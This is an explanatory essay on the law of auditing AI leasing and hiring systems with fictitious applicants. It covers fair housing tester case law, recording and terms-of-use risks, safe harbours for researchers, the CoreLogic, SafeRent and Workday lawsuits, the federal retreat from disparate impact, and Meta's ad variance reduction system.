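An auditor who sends a leasing chatbot inquiries from invented renters is deceiving the landlord, and she may also be breaking the website's terms of use. Human testers have deceived landlords for decades. American courts accept this as long as the tester behaves like an ordinary customer, although some states forbid secretly recording the conversation. An auditor of AI systems is now unlikely to be prosecuted merely for breaking a website's terms, but the company can still sue her for breach of contract or close her accounts.

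### Lying to the manager

In June 1978 Cynthia Richardson and her sister, who were Black, visited an apartment complex in Chicago Ridge, Illinois, that was advertising two-bedroom apartments. The manager told them the last one had just been taken. Richardson testified that she phoned when she got home, without giving her name, and was told that at least two were available. A local fair housing group then sent a White investigator, Joan Elbert. The manager showed Elbert one apartment and told her about another. About half an hour later, the manager told Richardson that nothing was available.

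The trial judge ruled for the owner, partly because he distrusted Elbert as a "professional tester" who admitted giving the manager false information. In *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ordered a new trial. It regretted the deception but called it "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination". It added that tests help honest landlords by quickly disproving false accusations.

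The judges thought that testers' evidence might deserve extra weight, because testers are probably more careful and dispassionate than people who believe they are victims. That is a little generous, since a tester may work for the group that is suing, but the landlord's lawyer can question her about that and about how the group designed the test. In a 1995 case about undercover journalists, the same court also said that testers who pose as home buyers are not trespassing.

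Freiberg and Squires report another ethical objection, that repeated visits take up agents' time with deceptive inquiries. This matters less when the auditor tests software, as long as no employee has to read the messages.

Wisconsin's 1965 law against housing discrimination also made it illegal to test for discrimination, as Freiberg recounts in Shelterforce's *Press 'Record' To Catch Fair Housing Violators* (2022). The state's real estate industry had supported the law. A federal court struck down the ban on testing in 1975 because it conflicted with the Fair Housing Act.

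### Why an ordinary question is not entrapment

A writer for the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused a fair housing programme of "entrapment and fraud as well as extortion". For years the government avoided testing because it feared that courts would treat it as entrapment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Use of Housing Bias Testers Seen as Powerful Yet Controversial Tool*, but by the mid-1990s even real estate groups had dropped their opposition.

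Entrapment occurs when law enforcement officials induce someone to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. MassLandlords, a landlords' association, explains in *Landlords in Mass. Sued for Discrimination Following Watchdog Sting Operation* that its members should not count on this defence, because it applies to criminal charges and housing discrimination cases are civil. A private tester is also not a law enforcement official. Most importantly, the tester does not induce the landlord to break the law, because a question about vacancies gives an honest landlord no reason to lie.

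A better objection from the Mises Institute's writer was that the testers in one trial did not match. If they could afford different homes, the agents may have been right to show them different neighbourhoods. This objection concerns the strength of the evidence, and a landlord can raise it in court.

A tester can still go too far by suggesting the discrimination she is testing for. Suppose she poses as a landlord and asks a letting agent to send her no Black tenants. If the agent agrees, he shows he is willing to discriminate, but he can say she gave him the idea. Similarly, an auditor who orders a chatbot to play a racist landlord learns little about how it treats renters. She gets stronger evidence by asking it what a renter would ask.

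### Secret recordings

The manager in Chicago Ridge claimed that Elbert had asked her to hold the apartment, which would have explained why she had nothing for Richardson. Elbert denied it, and a recording would have settled the question.

Freiberg, who has carried a recorder in more than 1,500 tests, describes a case in Queens, New York, in which recordings helped. A building superintendent told Black testers that he had no apartments and showed apartments to White testers. His wife had spoken to some of the testers first, and the defendants asked the judge to drop her from the lawsuit because she didn't work for the owner. After reviewing the recordings, the judge kept her in the case as a "gatekeeper" who had helped White testers and discouraged Black ones. The defendants settled for $341,000 the day before trial.

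In most states a tester can record a conversation she takes part in. But Freiberg counts 11 states, including California, Florida and Illinois, that require everyone's consent to record in person. About 35% of Americans live in them. The Justice Department's testers record there anyway, on the theory that federal law overrides state law, but private groups have no such protection. A constitutional challenge may not help these groups, because in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld Oregon's restrictions on secretly recording people in person.

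Secret recording is a felony in Maryland, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. *Improving the Accuracy of Maryland's Fair Housing Tests*, which advocates changing the law, argues that the ban doubles the cost of testing because groups have to send two people to do what one could do with a recorder.

A 2026 bill would have made an exception for testers who work for governments or nonprofit civil rights groups. Groups could have used the recordings to enforce fair housing law, but not as evidence before the state's own courts and agencies, according to the analysis in the Maryland General Assembly's *Evidence* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 12, and the House passed an amended version by 113 to 19 on 13 April. Four days later, the legislature's page for the bill still showed no Senate vote on the amendments.

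Testers of text chatbots mostly avoid this problem because they only need to keep the messages they receive, but testers who phone an AI leasing agent still face it. Maryland's ban covers both phone calls and in-person conversations, but the bill's exception mentioned only "oral" communications, so it might not have protected someone who recorded such a call.

### Testing written into law: France and Belgium

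In the 1990s the French group SOS Racisme sent testers to nightclubs to see whether doormen turned away people of North African origin. An appeal court refused to consider this kind of evidence because it thought the method unfair. France's highest court overruled it in June 2002 (Neven, Ringelheim and van der Plancke, *Les tests de situation et la méthode du client-mystère*, 2022). Criminal judges may not reject evidence only because someone obtained it unfairly or even illegally. They must let both sides argue about it and then decide how much it proves.

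Since 2006 the French penal code has treated discrimination as a crime even if the victim made the request only to prove the discrimination. A 2017 amendment applies a similar rule to civil cases when the discrimination harmed the victim. A committee of the Assemblée nationale found that many French companies test themselves voluntarily, but that this has not made testing accessible to victims.

Belgium has let federal labour inspectors pose as customers or job applicants since 2018, but only with a prosecutor's written approval and without provoking the employer. This means inspectors may give the employer a chance to discriminate but may not create or strengthen the intention to do so. The original law had so many other conditions that Belgium loosened it in 2022.

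| | 2018 law | After the 2022 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a test | Objective signs of discrimination, a complaint or report, and supporting patterns in databases | Any one of these |
| What inspectors can investigate | Criminal offences, which in employment meant mainly intentional discrimination by race or sex | Discrimination on any protected characteristic |
| Inspector who breaks the law during a test | Escapes punishment if the offence was no more serious than the one under investigation | Commits no offence if a prosecutor approved the act in advance and it was necessary and proportionate |
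| Outside help | No provision | Allowed for tasks such as writing CVs |

The old rule could fail to protect inspectors who committed offences in order to test for discrimination. Discrimination usually carries a month to a year in prison, while forgery can carry more than five years. An inspector who forged a diploma for a fictitious applicant might therefore have committed a more serious offence than the employer and lost her protection.

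Inspectors rarely used the power. Neven and colleagues report that by January 2022 the federal service had run two tests, both in 2019. According to The Brussels Times' *'Mystery calls' unable to fight employment discrimination in Belgium*, the first two approved cases led to no recorded offence. The Brussels region has its own inspectors, who ran eight tests between 2018 and 2021. They received 45 reports in the first three years, according to The Brussels Times' *Undercover discrimination testing to be expanded in Brussels labour market*, and the equality body Unia called the procedure too laborious. Requiring a complaint was a particular mistake, because victims rarely complain.

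Wallonia has since written tests into its employment law, in the Parlement wallon's *Décret modifiant diverses dispositions relatives à la politique de l'emploi* (2024). Flanders planned to start tests across its labour market in December 2026, using matched applications that differ in age or ethnic background. Belga News Agency's *Flanders to introduce labour market discrimination tests across all sectors* reports that the government will publish only anonymous results for each sector and will not punish anyone. The Flemish programme is research testing, and its first results are due in spring 2028.

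#### Invented names and credentials

Using a false name in public is a minor crime in Belgium, so Neven and colleagues advise private testers there to use their own. Belgian courts can accept evidence from a tester who used a false name, but the tester still risks prosecution. This is a serious obstacle for an automated audit that works by changing the applicant's name.

American law is looser about false names but can be strict about false qualifications. The law professor Clark urged Congress to let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission run tests and to exempt them from laws against misrepresenting an applicant's credentials. Private auditors have no such exemption, so where they can, they should avoid giving fictitious applicants professional licences, such as a nursing licence, or degrees from real universities.

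Courts may award only small damages for a false application. In the 1990s two ABC reporters used false CVs to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion and secretly filmed there. A jury awarded the company more than $5.5 million, but in 1999 an appeals court reduced this to $2. An auditor who withdraws every successful application does the employer less harm than the reporters did, but may still have to pay for a lawyer.

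### Is breaking a website's terms a crime?

Websites often forbid accounts under false names, automated requests and scraping (copying data in bulk). Some software companies also forbid customers to publish benchmark results. An automated paired test could easily break several of these rules.

The most serious risk used to come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer without authorization or "exceed authorized access". If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, a researcher could go to prison for opening a fake account.

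Christian Sandvig and other researchers sued the government in 2016 to remove that threat. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fictitious job seekers and employers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that merely breaking a public website's terms is not a crime under the Act. He reasoned that such terms are long and change often, and that private companies should not be able to write criminal law through them. Because the planned research was legal under this reading, he dismissed the case without ruling on whether the First Amendment protected it.

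One trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, but the Supreme Court took a similar view the next year. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in exchange for money. He broke department policy, but the Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. The test is whether the user is entitled to access the part of the computer in question, whatever her motive.

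A leasing chatbot that answers anyone has no technical barrier to keep testers out. But the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can legally close off access, or whether a contract can too. A company could still argue that its terms prohibit testers from using the chatbot.

The Justice Department has made prosecution less likely. Under its 2022 charging policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what an auditor does, is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. But the policy is only guidance to prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it.

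The risk rises if the auditor gets around a barrier or continues after the company tells her to stop. In 2016 an appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The ruling came before *Van Buren*, but an auditor who gets such a letter should still stop until a lawyer has read it.

### Contracts, copyright and closed accounts

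A researcher who has committed no crime may still have broken a contract. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the hacking law. Later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. The company accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

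A nonprofit auditor is in a better legal position than a business that depends on another company's data, because an AI company would have trouble proving that a few thousand questions caused it much loss. The company might point to customers who left after the auditor published her results, but a court may not let it recover that loss. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism.

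Housing testers may have one more defence. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to threaten or interfere with people because they helped others exercise their fair housing rights. A tester could plausibly argue that a landlord violates this provision by enforcing a ban on fake accounts against her, but the landlord would reply that he enforces the ban against everyone.

Copyright law creates a narrower risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. An auditor who asks a chatbot about apartments doesn't circumvent any such measure, but one who bypasses a login to reach the program behind it might break the law even if she copies nothing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. It concluded that the researchers'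 difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, not from the copyright rule.

That conclusion fits the way companies usually stop research, by closing the researchers' accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook cited privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. An official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

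A suspension is especially damaging to a continuous audit because it can interrupt the record just when the system changes. The auditor could open new accounts, but the company would already have withdrawn its permission, which would weaken her legal position.

### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, describes how unclear rules discouraged researchers. AI companies' documents often welcomed independent research but did not explain what testing their policies allowed. Many researchers hesitated to red team OpenAI's models (probe them for dangerous behaviour), even though OpenAI often did not enforce its rules. Midjourney, an image-generator company, threatened account suspension or legal action in terms that could deter research into copyright infringement.

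Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under the technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that work. To keep out people who only pretend to do research, a company could let an independent body such as a university vet researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal against suspensions.

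A researcher needs both promises, because she could lose her account on the first day without the technical one and could be sued without the legal one.

A follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed standard reports for AI flaws and a shared centre to pass them on to every developer affected. It also recommended that companies extend their disclosure programmes beyond security. This matters for paired testing because many programmes protect people who report security flaws, and that protection would not cover a tester who reports that a chatbot offers fewer tours to Black renters.

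Even a generous promise from the model's developer would not fully protect someone who tests a landlord's chatbot, because it does not bind the landlord or the company that built the chatbot. The tester has to deal with the landlord's terms and perhaps also that company's. Before each round of tests, she should check all the terms that apply and save a dated copy, because companies can change them at any time.

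### Europe's right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to some data. The European Commission designates these services, which generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks such as discrimination can ask for data that is already public. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to apply for internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

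The Commission has used the law against companies that obstruct researchers. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for requesting public data were too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, for three breaches. One breach was obstructing access to public data, partly through terms that banned eligible researchers from scraping it.

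This shows that a regulator can override a website's terms, but the Act would not help with most of the systems in a housing audit. A leasing chatbot or tenant screening program will not have 45 million users, though a general chatbot with a search function might. Article 40 also gives researchers a right to data but no right to pose as customers, so it would be most useful as a supplement to covert tests.

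### Which of the companies' worries would registration meet?

Companies have some good reasons to restrict testing. A fraudster who wants to learn how to get past a tenant screening program might send many of the same requests as an auditor, and the company can't tell them apart. Registration would help if an independent body kept the list of testers. The company could suspend a suspicious account, ask that body whether the account belonged to a tester, and restore it if so. The company should not get the list in advance, because it could then give the testers special treatment.

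Paired tests raise few privacy problems, since the applicants are fictitious. Auditors who collect real renters' conversations or scrape their profiles create a much larger risk, and registration alone does not reduce it. The scheme's rules would have to limit what auditors collect and how long they keep it.

Several hundred pairs of test inquiries are trivial for most chatbots but a substantial burden if staff follow up on every one. A scheme could cap the number of tests and stop several groups from testing the same small landlord at once. It could also require testers to cancel tours promptly so that real renters can have the appointments.

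Companies also fear false accusations. Unia examined 118 employers in Ghent after a round of job application tests and sent formal notices to 90, according to The Brussels Times' *UNIA cites 90 Ghent companies for hiring discrimination*. It already had signs that an objective reason might explain the difference in treatment at the other 28. The employers' association Voka complained that such tests feed a mistaken belief that discrimination is widespread.

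Registration cannot prevent mistakes like these, but its rules could require testers to repeat a suspicious result, show the company the transcripts and give it time to reply before they publish. Unia used its notices to start a discussion in which employers could explain themselves. A company whose software is tested could also run the same inquiries itself and check whether it gets the same answers.

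## Who answers for what a test of an AI system finds?

Suppose an auditor repeats her tests, shows the developer her transcripts, and correctly concludes that its screening software marks Black applicants down. Her finding deters nobody unless someone is legally responsible for the discrimination. A landlord or employer who uses the software remains responsible for his own decisions. Whether the developer is also responsible depends largely on how much of the decision its software makes.

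The developer's liability matters because customers may not know how its program works. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described an extreme hypothetical. A developer secretly designs hiring software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it without knowing. The lawyer for Workday, the software company being sued, accepted that such employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the developer were exempt too, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

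### The three-step test

The best-known lawsuits over screening software rely mainly on disparate impact. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers such claims. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, the Second Circuit followed a three-step test from HUD's regulations, which closely resembles the one in employment law. First, the renter must show that a particular practice causes, or predictably will cause, disproportionate harm. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. If the defendant does so, the renter must show that a less discriminatory practice could serve that purpose.

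Suppose a landlord rejects everyone with a criminal record, which excludes 30% of Black applicants and 15% of White ones. A renter could use those figures at the first step. The landlord might answer that the ban protects his other tenants. The renter could still win by showing that a ban limited to recent violent convictions would protect those tenants just as well and exclude fewer Black applicants.

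A person with only a single bad experience to point to rarely gets past the first step. Carmen Arroyo, the renter in the CoreLogic case, also complained about the paperwork the company required before it would show her the file on her disabled son, whose legal affairs she managed. Hers was the only request of that kind the company had ever received, so she could not show that its policy harmed disabled people as a group.

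### Who rejected Mikhail Arroyo?

In April 2016 Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's program for searching criminal records, and turned him down. Arroyo did not find out why until December. The program had found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the authorities there later withdrew. Mikhail did not get permission to move in until more than a year after he applied.

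CrimSAFE searches records from over 800 jurisdictions, but the landlord decides which types of offence count, whether a charge is enough without a conviction, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. The program produces a report with a "lease decision" based on those criteria. WinnResidential's reports carried a default message telling staff to verify that the records applied to the applicant and then follow their own screening policies. But WinnResidential had set the program to hide the details from staff in the building, because it feared that their commissions might influence them. The leasing agent saw only that a record existed, and told Arroyo that her son's application had failed.

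After a ten-day trial, a district judge held that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. The appeals judges disagreed, because the Act excludes no class of defendant. It forbids refusing to rent, and also conduct that will "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of race, and those words concern results. Courts had already considered claims against banks, insurers and local governments. The judges also noted that in 1988 Congress let landlords exclude people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs. That exception would be pointless if the Act did not otherwise cover the use of criminal records.

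CoreLogic still won, because the judges found that it had not caused the refusal. Harm that a company could foresee must also follow at the first step after the company's conduct, and here several of WinnResidential's own decisions came in between. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have left out old records and mere charges. The judges replied that federal law lets the company report them and that it was not responsible for what a landlord might do with accurate information.

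The trial judge had found that no landlord could reasonably believe that CoreLogic makes housing decisions for it. That is hard to reconcile with WinnResidential's reply to Arroyo's complaint to the state, which said that it did not know the facts behind criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Each company could blame the other, but WinnResidential had chosen the criteria and hidden the details from its own staff, so the judges had good reason to treat the refusal as WinnResidential's. Arroyo had already settled with WinnResidential.

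### When the developer sets the criteria

The same reasoning could count against a developer whose program scores applicants by its own criteria. Arroyo's lawyers relied on a "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which an employer can be liable when a manager fires someone because of a biased supervisor's report. The judges rejected the comparison because the screening policies had not come from CoreLogic and WinnResidential was not a "mere conduit" for them. The criteria behind a proprietary score do come from the developer, and a landlord who can't see or change them and nearly always follows the score seems to be a conduit.

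The developer would reply that the landlord bought the score, chose the pass mark and could have overruled the result. That defense might succeed under a strict reading of the first-step rule, since the landlord always makes the final refusal. The Second Circuit has not ruled on such a product, and its decisions bind federal courts in only three states.

To help tell whether a gap in treatment comes from a program's developer or from a landlord, an auditor could send the same matched pairs to many landlords who use the program. The developer's part of the system is the more likely cause if the gap is similar despite the landlords' different settings, whereas a gap at only one landlord is more likely to come from his settings or staff. The auditor would need the landlords' records to learn how often they overrule the program.

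### The settlement with SafeRent

CoreLogic's tenant screening business now operates as SafeRent, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*. The center helped represent renters in that case, another one against the company, which concerned the SafeRent Score, a rating of rental applicants. Cohen Milstein, the renters' law firm, says that landlords could not adjust the score and that it ignored housing vouchers, though housing authorities paid on average over 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that rate, the renter would owe about $540 of a $2,000 rent.

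A paired test would have missed this problem. If an auditor had submitted two applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a voucher, a score that ignored vouchers would have been the same for both. The renters complained that the score ignored vouchers and that this had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.

In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley held that the Fair Housing Act applied to SafeRent and that the renters had a plausible claim, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. Six days earlier, the trial judge in Connecticut had decided that the Act did not apply to the same company. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concerned different products and Kelley was deciding only whether the renters' allegations, if true, would support a claim.

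The case never reached trial. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for renters, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The money for renters went to Massachusetts voucher holders whom landlords had rejected because of their scores. Kelley approved the settlement in November 2024 and kept power to oversee it for five years. SafeRent admitted no liability, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024).

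SafeRent also accepted limits on what it can tell landlords about voucher holders. It cannot give a score, or a recommendation based on one, unless the National Fair Housing Alliance or a similar organization has validated the score for those applicants. Both sides must agree on any substitute for the Alliance, according to Cohen Milstein's *SafeRent Motion Certify the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024). Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, and these restrictions last five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

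The validation clause gives an outside organization power only if SafeRent wants to score voucher holders again. The company can avoid the review by not scoring them.

### Is Workday an employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

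Federal employment laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Lin held that Workday could be such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional job of rejecting candidates. She held that it made no difference whether a program or a person did this job. She contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet company. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

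Lin was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue. She thought it plausible that Workday's software had caused the rejections, since the software was the common factor across many employers and industries. An auditor who sent matched pairs of applications to the same employers would have much stronger evidence, because the auditor could compare each rejection with the treatment of a similar applicant.

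Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that a developer's liability should depend on how much weight its software carries in the decision. A program that rejects people before any human sees them would make its developer an agent, but a searchable database of candidates would not. If the program only makes recommendations, the developer's status would depend on whether recruiters really consider the recommendations or approve almost all of them.

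On this view, a company that only publishes a model for others to download is not the agent of an employer who builds a hiring tool with it. Even strong evidence of bias from testing the model directly might therefore not make the publisher liable under this theory, though the employer would still have to answer for using the model.

Chang counts Lin's order, California's new employment regulations and the latest version of Mobley's complaint as three independent sources of support for this approach. They are not very independent, since the regulations and the complaint came after Lin's order and use similar language. Chang also points out that developers and their customers can decide by contract who pays for a lawsuit. This could weaken deterrence if the employer has to pay but cannot fix the software.

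#### The case since then

In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over forty could join. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period. In June 2026 she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that the allegations are false, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications.

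On 6 July 2026, a judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday may still win on that point later. Two federal appeals courts have held that the law gives job applicants no such claim, HR Dive reports. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

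Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but in June 2026 a judge held that attorney-client privilege covers its bias-testing data, so the applicants suing the company cannot see the data. The ruling strengthens the case for outside testing, because an independent auditor can publish her results.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already withdrawn its guidance on disparate impact in hiring software. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from the lending rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In December the Justice Department removed it from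 its rules for programmes that receive federal money.

HUD proposed repealing its disparate impact regulations, including the three-step test, on 14 January 2026. It accepted comments until 13 February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, describes a proposal, although its title suggests the repeal is final. The Second Circuit still used HUD's test when it decided the CoreLogic case on 20 February.

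Even a final repeal would not end disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute, and an executive order cannot change either law.

#### The arguments over repeal

HUD argued that its rules had created tests that were not explicit in the Act and presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups, according to Compliance Alliance's *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026). HUD also said that courts, not an agency, should make these decisions, as Schwartz reports in *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). Critics of disparate impact also worry that companies will adjust decisions by race to avoid being sued over unequal numbers. This concern is serious with software because a developer could tune a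 program until every group passed at the same rate.

But the claim about a presumption is overstated. A renter has to prove that a particular practice caused the gap, and the defendant can then justify the practice. Arroyo lost at the first step even though WinnResidential had rejected her son because of the product's report. HUD's point about the courts is stronger, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But leaving everything to judges could make the law less predictable. The Second Circuit noted that appeals courts already describe the required causal link differently.

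Software can exclude a group without anyone intending it and without using race as an input, and a ban on disparate treatment alone may not cover such a system. This is the strongest argument against the retreat from disparate impact. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that repeal may narrow one of the few remaining ways to challenge structural barriers to stable housing.

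Enforcement will probably suffer first. If agencies stop bringing these cases, private plaintiffs will have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves, while fair housing groups are finding it harder to get funding and establish standing.

### Why evidence from matched pairs is safer

Disparate treatment remains illegal, and HUD has said it will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Paired tests produce direct evidence of unequal treatment, and the Second Circuit has noted that a single incident can be enough for a disparate treatment claim.

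Mobley's lawsuit shows what paired tests could add. Lin accepted that Workday's software might have inferred his race from his historically Black college and his age from his graduation year. But she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. One way to support such a claim is to show that similar applicants outside the protected group did better, a comparison that Mobley lacked and that paired tests are designed to provide.

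It is less clear whose intention the comparison would prove. If a program rejects an application with a typically Black name and accepts an otherwise identical one with a typically White name, the developer can say nobody designed it to do that. A judge might treat the program like a human recruiter who had made the same two decisions, or demand evidence that some person wanted the result.

An auditor could strengthen the evidence by reporting the problem to the company and testing again. If the company kept using the program unchanged, it could no longer claim ignorance. Its lawyers would cite the rule Lin applied, that knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it, but that rule concerns policies that happen to harm one group more. A company that knows its program responds to race itself is in a weaker position.

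The auditor must also be careful about what she changes. If she adds a gap to someone's work history and the score falls, she has shown that the program penalizes gaps. To connect this penalty with disability, she would need further evidence, such as statistics on who has such gaps.

### What state laws add

State law may matter more as federal agencies withdraw. The states differ in whom they regulate and who can sue:

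- **California:** Regulations from October 2025 define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function, even through an automated system. Applicants can sue. In June 2026 Lin held that people applying for jobs in other states could use California law against Workday, because it had allegedly acted from its headquarters there.
- **Illinois:** Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, or use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. They must also give notice that they are using AI. These duties fall on employers, not developers, and individuals can bring claims under the state's Human Rights Act.
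- **New Jersey:** In December 2025 the state adopted detailed disparate impact rules, which cover automated tools in housing and lending as well as employment. Individuals can sue under the state's general discrimination law.
- **Colorado:** The AI law passed in 2024 required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but only the attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed these duties in 2025 before they took effect, so nobody should assume that they apply in their original form.

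An auditor who finds discrimination in Illinois or New Jersey could therefore help an injured applicant sue. Under Colorado's original law, the auditor would have had to persuade the attorney general to act.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticized Colorado's law by name in the order. An executive order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling that federal law overrides it. General discrimination laws like New Jersey's are probably harder to attack than laws written specifically for AI, because they also apply when a person makes the decision.

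## What happened where continuing outside audits were required or agreed?

Some companies have agreed to regular outside audits of their systems, and New York City and the European Union require them. The most informative audit was one that the lending company Upstart agreed to, in which a civil rights law firm found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often. Meta's reviewer confirmed that the company was meeting its targets for housing advertisements, but had to rely on Meta's own counts. New York City's law has produced few public audits, and the European audits mostly check whether platforms follow the required procedures.

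| | Meta's housing ads | Upstart's loans | New York hiring tools | Large EU platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Meta, with the Justice Department's consent | Upstart and two advocacy groups together | The employer or software company | The platform |
| Who paid | Meta | Unclear | Whoever hired the auditor | The platform |
| Access | Totals for each ad | The model and its data | Results for past applicants, or test data | Internal data, staff and premises |
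| How often | Every four months | Four reports in three years | Yearly | Yearly |
| What became public | Reviewer's reports | Monitor's reports | Summary of results | Audit report, with redactions |
| After a bad result | Explanation and repair, then possibly court | Recommendations | No required change | Follow the advice or explain why not |
| End | June 2026 | March 2024 | No end date | No end date |

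### Meta's housing advertisements

ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude Black users. Nearly six years later, Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled with the Justice Department. The department also alleged that the software Meta used to predict who would find an ad relevant skewed the ad's audience by race and sex, even when the advertiser excluded nobody.

In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a system that would reduce the skew and to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. Because the maximum penalty was so low, the new system mattered far more than the money. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on numerical targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and the department could resume its case, which gave Meta a reason to accept meaningful targets.

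#### How the system works

Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who could have seen each housing ad with the people who did. The first group, the eligible audience, is users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. Users who see more ads count for more. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

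The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions (the times Meta displayed it):

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible audience for an apartment ad is 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, but the impressions are 68% White, 9% Black, 13% Hispanic and 10% other. The variance is ½ × (8 + 6 + 2 + 0), or 8%. Meta would have to move 8% of the impressions between groups to match the eligible audience.

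The system reduces the variance by changing bids. Ads compete in an automatic auction for each chance to appear, and Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf. When the variance is too high, the system raises the ad's bid for users who seem likely to reduce it and lowers the bid for others. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the variance, and it doesn't receive any individual's race or sex.

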